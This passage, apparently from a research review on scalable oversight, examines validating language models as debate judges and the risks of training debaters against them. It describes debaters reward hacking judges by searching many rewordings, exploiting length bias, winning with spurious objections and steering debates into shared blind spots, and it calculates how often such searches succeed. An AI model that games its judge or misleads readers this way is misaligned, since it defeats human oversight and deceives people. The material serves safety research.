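The best reply is that researchers don't have to validate the model again for every study. A validation with two groups of 4,760 people uses about as many people as nine studies designed to detect an 8.6-point shift, so the model saves money from the tenth study onwards. Hullman and colleagues describe a sound way to validate a model once for many studies. Researchers list all the cases in advance, for instance every combination of 200 debates, two sides and five rewording instructions, and choose at random which ones people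 will judge. They use some of the judged cases to select a prompt and the rest to estimate the model's error. That estimate holds for the whole list, even if the model has memorized some of the texts.

This works for a laboratory that wants to run the same check repeatedly, such as testing how rewording each new debater's arguments in technical language changes verdicts. It works less well for discovering new weaknesses, because a new kind of edit won't be on the list. Schröder and colleagues found that models missed small changes of meaning in moral scenarios, and concluded that researchers should validate a model against people for every new application.

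Researchers can test whether a validation carries over to new kinds of edit by leaving whole kinds out. For example, they could choose the model and prompt using jargon, padding and emotional rewrites, then run the equivalence test on fake citations. Repeating this with each kind left out in turn shows how often the match between the model and human judges carries over. Holding out a random tenth of the edits would not test this, because the edits used to choose the model and prompt would still include every kind.

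Testing six kinds of edit with a 3-point margin would take about 57,000 people and $257,000. If the model passed all six, and the six were a random sample of the kinds a debater might use, up to 39% of other kinds could still fail (at 95% confidence). Getting that figure below 10% would take 29 kinds without a failure. A debater in training doesn't pick its edits at random, so the real risk could be higher. Most laboratories would do better to use the same human verdicts for the corrected estimate, which doesn't require the model's shifts to match people's.

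A validation also goes out of date. Harding and colleagues note that moral opinions can change quickly while a model's training data stay fixed, and readers may become warier of AI-written arguments as they see more of them. When a developer replaces the model, researchers can run the new version on the old texts and compare its verdicts with the existing human ones. They should keep some of those texts and verdicts unpublished so that later models can't learn them in training.

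### What to report

Readers can judge a claim that language models can replace human judges only if they know exactly what the researchers tested. Yang's checklist covers the population, the outcome, the margin, the sample sizes and the result of the equivalence test. A study of debate edits should report at least the following.

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, settings and dates | GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 2026 judges reacted to fake citations in opposite directions |
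| Every prompt tried, and the edits used to choose among them | Each prompt tried on the test edits is another chance to pass by luck |
| Kinds of edit and types of debate, including the kinds held out | The claim extends only to what the researchers tested |
| The margin, when it was set, and the 90% interval for the difference | A margin chosen after seeing the results can make almost any model pass |
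| The human shift, its standard error, and whether a prediction of zero would pass | Without these, a pass may only mean that people barely moved |
| Who the human judges were, how many read each version, and whom the researchers excluded | Law students and federal judges reacted differently to the same case |

The report should also list the models and kinds of edit that failed. If researchers test ten kinds of edit and publish only the four that passed, readers will overestimate how often edits change a model's verdicts the way they change people's, and may drop human judges from studies where they are most needed.

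## Risks when debaters are trained or tested against simulated judges

A debater in training is rewarded for winning, so if one wording in a hundred sways the judge, the debater has an incentive to find that wording and reuse it. Survey writers have no such incentive, so odd wordings that sway respondents turn up by accident and their effects partly average out. Testing randomly chosen edits shows how often an edit changes the verdict, but the risk in training depends on whether the debater can find any edit that does.

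### How a search defeats a judge that is nearly always stable

Suppose a model judge keeps its verdict after 99% of meaning-preserving edits. In the holiday debate it would correctly choose Alaska, but the debater arguing for Bali can try n rewordings on the judge and submit the best one. If each rewording has an independent 1% chance of changing the verdict, the chance that at least one of them wins is

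1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Rewordings tried | Chance that Bali wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 16 | 15% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

Picking the best of 16 versions, as Khan and colleagues did, would already raise the 1% to 15%, and a debater in training may argue thousands of times.

A judge with the same 1% average can also be much safer. Suppose no rewording ever works in 90 debates out of 100, perhaps because the judge knows the answer, while one rewording in ten works in the other ten debates. A random edit still changes the verdict 1% of the time, but a debater with 300 tries wins only those ten debates, instead of the 95 it would win if the rate were 1% in every debate. A study that tries one edit on each debate can't distinguish these two judges. Researchers who want to know how easily a debater could exploit a judge in training need to try many edits on each debate and report the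 share of debates in which at least one works.

### What happened when models trained against model judges

Two experiments from 2026 tested model judges under this kind of pressure. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using the verdicts of a smaller, fixed Gemini model as the reward. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means earning reward by exploiting the judge's errors. The researchers kept the correct answers out of the training but could use them to count the judge's mistakes.

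When the solver had no opponent, the judge approved of more and more of its solutions while their accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without it and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. The two-point gain matters less than accuracy holding up after the peak, because a developer with no correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training.

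This favourable result depended on a word limit. In preliminary runs without one, the critic wrote increasingly long replies and won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debaters will exploit the judge unless something restricts them. Instructions did little to restrict them. A critic told to confirm correct solutions still learned to attack them, because only attacks earned reward.

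They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which solutions became more accurate but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections. The solver in that experiment could solve most of its problems at the start, which may explain why the results differ. Both experiments concern mathematics, where a judge can check at least some steps for itself, while a judge of a value-laden question has less to check.

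*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) compared judges using small models that answered school maths problems with no opponent. One judge went from accepting 57% of a solver's answers to new problems to accepting 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. None of the 12 pairings of solver and judge improved the solver's average accuracy on new problems by more than four percentage points.

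The next table shows four judges paired with the same solver. The first column of figures gives the chance that the judge scored a right answer above a wrong one before training. The second gives the rise in the share of wrong answers accepted, as a percentage of the largest possible rise.

| Judge | Right answer scored above wrong one, before training | Rise in wrong answers accepted, as share of the maximum |
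|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 67% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 83% | 85% |

Judges that were better at the start tended to be harder to fool, but the two that started at 84% ended 15 points apart. Wang also used measurements taken before training to predict how three new judges would fare, but the test was inconclusive. A judge's record on ordinary texts is a rough guide to how it will perform once a model has trained against it, and the same is probably true of its record on random edits.

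### Whose weakness the debater has found

A debater that learns to beat a model judge has found a weakness in that judge, which people may or may not share. In one of Wang's examples, the strongest judge accepted a neatly written solution that added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. Most people who checked the sum would notice the mistake. People may share model judges' preference for length, although the evidence from Liu and colleagues is inconclusive.

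If researchers treat every exploit that works on the model as a danger to people, they may restrict debaters for no benefit. Missing an exploit that works on people but not on the model is a more serious mistake. The sympathetic description of the defendant that appeared to sway federal judges did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. Training against GPT-4o would neither reward nor discourage such descriptions, so a debater might keep using them. It would look harmless in every test with GPT-4o and then mislead the people who read its arguments.

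A model judge that penalizes a trick which works on people creates a different problem. The judges from 2026 marked down answers with fake citations, so a debater trained against them would learn to leave the citations out. That is good behaviour, but the developer would learn nothing from it about how people would have reacted to the citations. If people later replace the model as the judge and training continues, the debater will have a new set of judges' weaknesses to explore.

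Training on human feedback can also encourage convincing answers that are factually wrong, according to work by Wen and colleagues that Kenton and colleagues cite. That work concerns single answers, with no opponent to object. Liu and colleagues studied debaters who had opponents, but they told the debaters which styles to use and did not study whether debaters would discover such styles by themselves. They also did not tailor the arguments to individual readers, which a trained debater might learn to do.

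To check whether an exploit learned against a model judge also works on people, researchers can save copies of the debater from before and after that training, have both argue the same questions, and show the debates to separate groups of people. If people reach the correct verdict 60% of the time with the first copy, detecting a fall to 50% with the second would take about 380 people per group. This would catch exploits that work on both the model and people. Finding exploits that work only on people requires human verdicts on arguments that no model judge helped select, made by debaters that no model judge helped train.

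### Allowing for errors on a small share of questions

A debate might be safe even when some of the judge's weaknesses can't be removed, as long as its rules account for wrong answers. Irving (2025) proposes such a rule in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, for debates that break a claim into small questions for people to answer. He assumes that people answer at most a fraction ε of the questions wrong, and that nobody knows which ones.

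In Irving's version, Alice argues that a claim is true and Bob that it is false. Bob may choose up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if her argument survives the worst possible errors in that fraction of answers. Bob's set of questions could be too large to write down, so Irving suggests using a frozen copy of Bob to determine, one question at a time, whether to replace the answer. The judge can sample questions to check that this copy doesn't replace too many answers.

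How much protection a low error rate on "all questions" gives depends on which questions are counted. Suppose people would be wrong about 100 of the 10,000 questions they might normally meet, or 1%. If trained debaters steer half of their debates to those 100 questions, people will be wrong half the time. A low error rate on the questions people normally receive therefore doesn't make debate safe, which is why Irving distinguishes those questions from the ones that trained debaters bring about.

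Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, asked how to measure ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. He also worried that the rule might give Bob too much power. A debate may depend on only 20 of the 10,000 questions, and Bob can replace 100 answers, so he could overwrite every answer that matters to Alice's case.

Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get better answers by giving larger teams of experts more time, and can use those answers to estimate ε. To support a claim, with 95% confidence, that people are wrong at most 1% of the time, the researchers would need about 300 randomly chosen questions without a single error. He also suggested raising ε until the debates stop making useful progress, then lowering it a little. He admitted that this "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that the developer can guard against while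 the debates still make useful progress, which could be smaller than the real error rate.

Even answers produced with more resources may not settle the hardest questions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current protocols assume one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly, although even experts will disagree on some research tasks.

Rewording questions without changing their meaning can establish a minimum human error rate without an answer key. Suppose a panel of people answers 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings with the same meaning, and the majority answer changes on six of them. One of the two answers must be wrong in each of those six cases, so at least six of the 200 answers, or 3%, are wrong. That would rule out an ε of 1% for these questions and wordings. But finding no changes would not show that the error rate is low,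 because people can give the same wrong answer to both wordings.

A simulated judge can suggest which questions and rewordings to put to people, and its verdicts can make an estimate based on a random sample of human errors more precise, but it can't provide the correct answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions with reliable answers, in areas such as detecting deception and unsafe plans. Panels of three people were wrong on 37.5% of the questions. Claude Sonnet was also wrong on 59% of the questions the panels got wrong, so using its answers to mark the panels would often have hidden their errors.

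A simulated judge is also a poor way to find out which questions trained debaters will raise. Debaters trained against it will steer towards its weaknesses, which may differ from people's. Measuring ε for people therefore requires debaters trained against people, or at least many human answers to the questions debaters choose.

### Juries that share a blind spot

Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can exploit a judge's systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. As a partial remedy, he proposes having a jury of people decide each debate. Juries help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but when jurors share a bias, combining their votes can make the error worse.

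A hypothetical jury of 11 shows both effects. Each juror is right 70% of the time on ordinary questions and 30% of the time on questions in a shared blind spot. Their errors are otherwise independent.

| Questions in the blind spot | One juror is right | The majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 84% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 34% | 16% |

The jury is much more accurate than one juror when few questions fall in the blind spot. But if a debater steers nearly every debate there, the jury becomes less accurate than one juror, because on those questions the majority is wrong more often than any single member.

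Testing the jury on ordinary questions would do little to reveal a shared blind spot, because the correlation between two jurors' errors is only about 0.06 when the blind spot covers 10% of questions. Panels of model judges are harder to rely on because their errors already overlap heavily on ordinary material. In Kohli's experiment, nine models gave about as much information as two independent judges. Even a new panel with a much lower correlation could share a blind spot that a debater would find during training.

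Adding judges makes a winning edit harder to find only if the judges differ in which edits sway them. Suppose three judges all favour Alaska, and each would switch to Bali after 1% of rewordings. If each judge responds to rewordings independently of the others, a given rewording sways a majority about 0.03% of the time. A debater who tries 300 rewordings then has a 9% chance of winning, compared with 95% against a single judge. If the same rewordings work on all three judges, the chance stays at 95%. Even against independent judges, a debater who tries about 10,000 rewordings has a 95% chance of winning.

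A panel of people and models may be more diverse than a panel of models alone. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the errors of human panels and a model, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. But they found no reliable way to tell which to trust when a human panel and a model disagreed. Even the best rules they tried were, on average, slightly less accurate than always using whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

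Letting people see a model's suggestions may also remove much of their diversity. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided panels were right 36.7% of the time, but panels that saw possible answers generated by Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time. The comparison was not randomized and the task was not debate, but the result is still a good reason to collect human verdicts before showing anyone the models' verdicts. Human jurors share blind spots too, so the gains from majority voting that Carro and colleagues observed might shrink against debaters trained to beat juries.

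### Models that expect people to be rational

A simulated judge may miss people's blind spots because language models expect people to choose more sensibly than they do. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Ryan Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) compared a large set of human choices between gambles with the predictions of models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The predictions were closer to the choices that would win the most money on average than to the choices people made.

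For example, a 60% chance of $100 is worth $60 on average, but many people would rather have a guaranteed $50. A model that assumes people maximize their average winnings will overestimate how many take the gamble. In a debate, a similar assumption of rationality would lead the model to predict that readers discount an appeal to "every seasoned traveller", so it would miss the verdict shift when an edit using that appeal works.

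The study found that models assumed people act more rationally than they do, both when simulating people and when predicting their choices, so telling a model judge to answer as an ordinary reader would may not fix the problem. People also tend to assume that others act rationally, and the models' interpretations of other people's choices closely matched human ones. A researcher who reads a simulated judge's verdicts may therefore find the wrong ones plausible because the researcher shares the model's assumption.

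Choosing between gambles is very different from judging arguments, and the models date from 2024. In Posner and Saran's newer test, GPT-4o also failed to predict that sympathy for a defendant would sway judges, which fits the same pattern. The models' exaggerated preference for inaction in moral dilemmas doesn't fit it. Overestimating human rationality could explain why a model doesn't respond to some edits that sway people, but not why it responds too strongly to others.

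A simulated judge that discounts empty appeals to authority is a better source of reward than one that is swayed by them as often as people are, because it trains debaters to rely on evidence. But it is a bad choice for testing whether those debaters can mislead people, who may be swayed by the appeals it discounts. If a developer uses one model for both jobs, the debater will have been trained to make arguments that model accepts, so the model's approval in testing is weak evidence that the arguments are safe for people to read.
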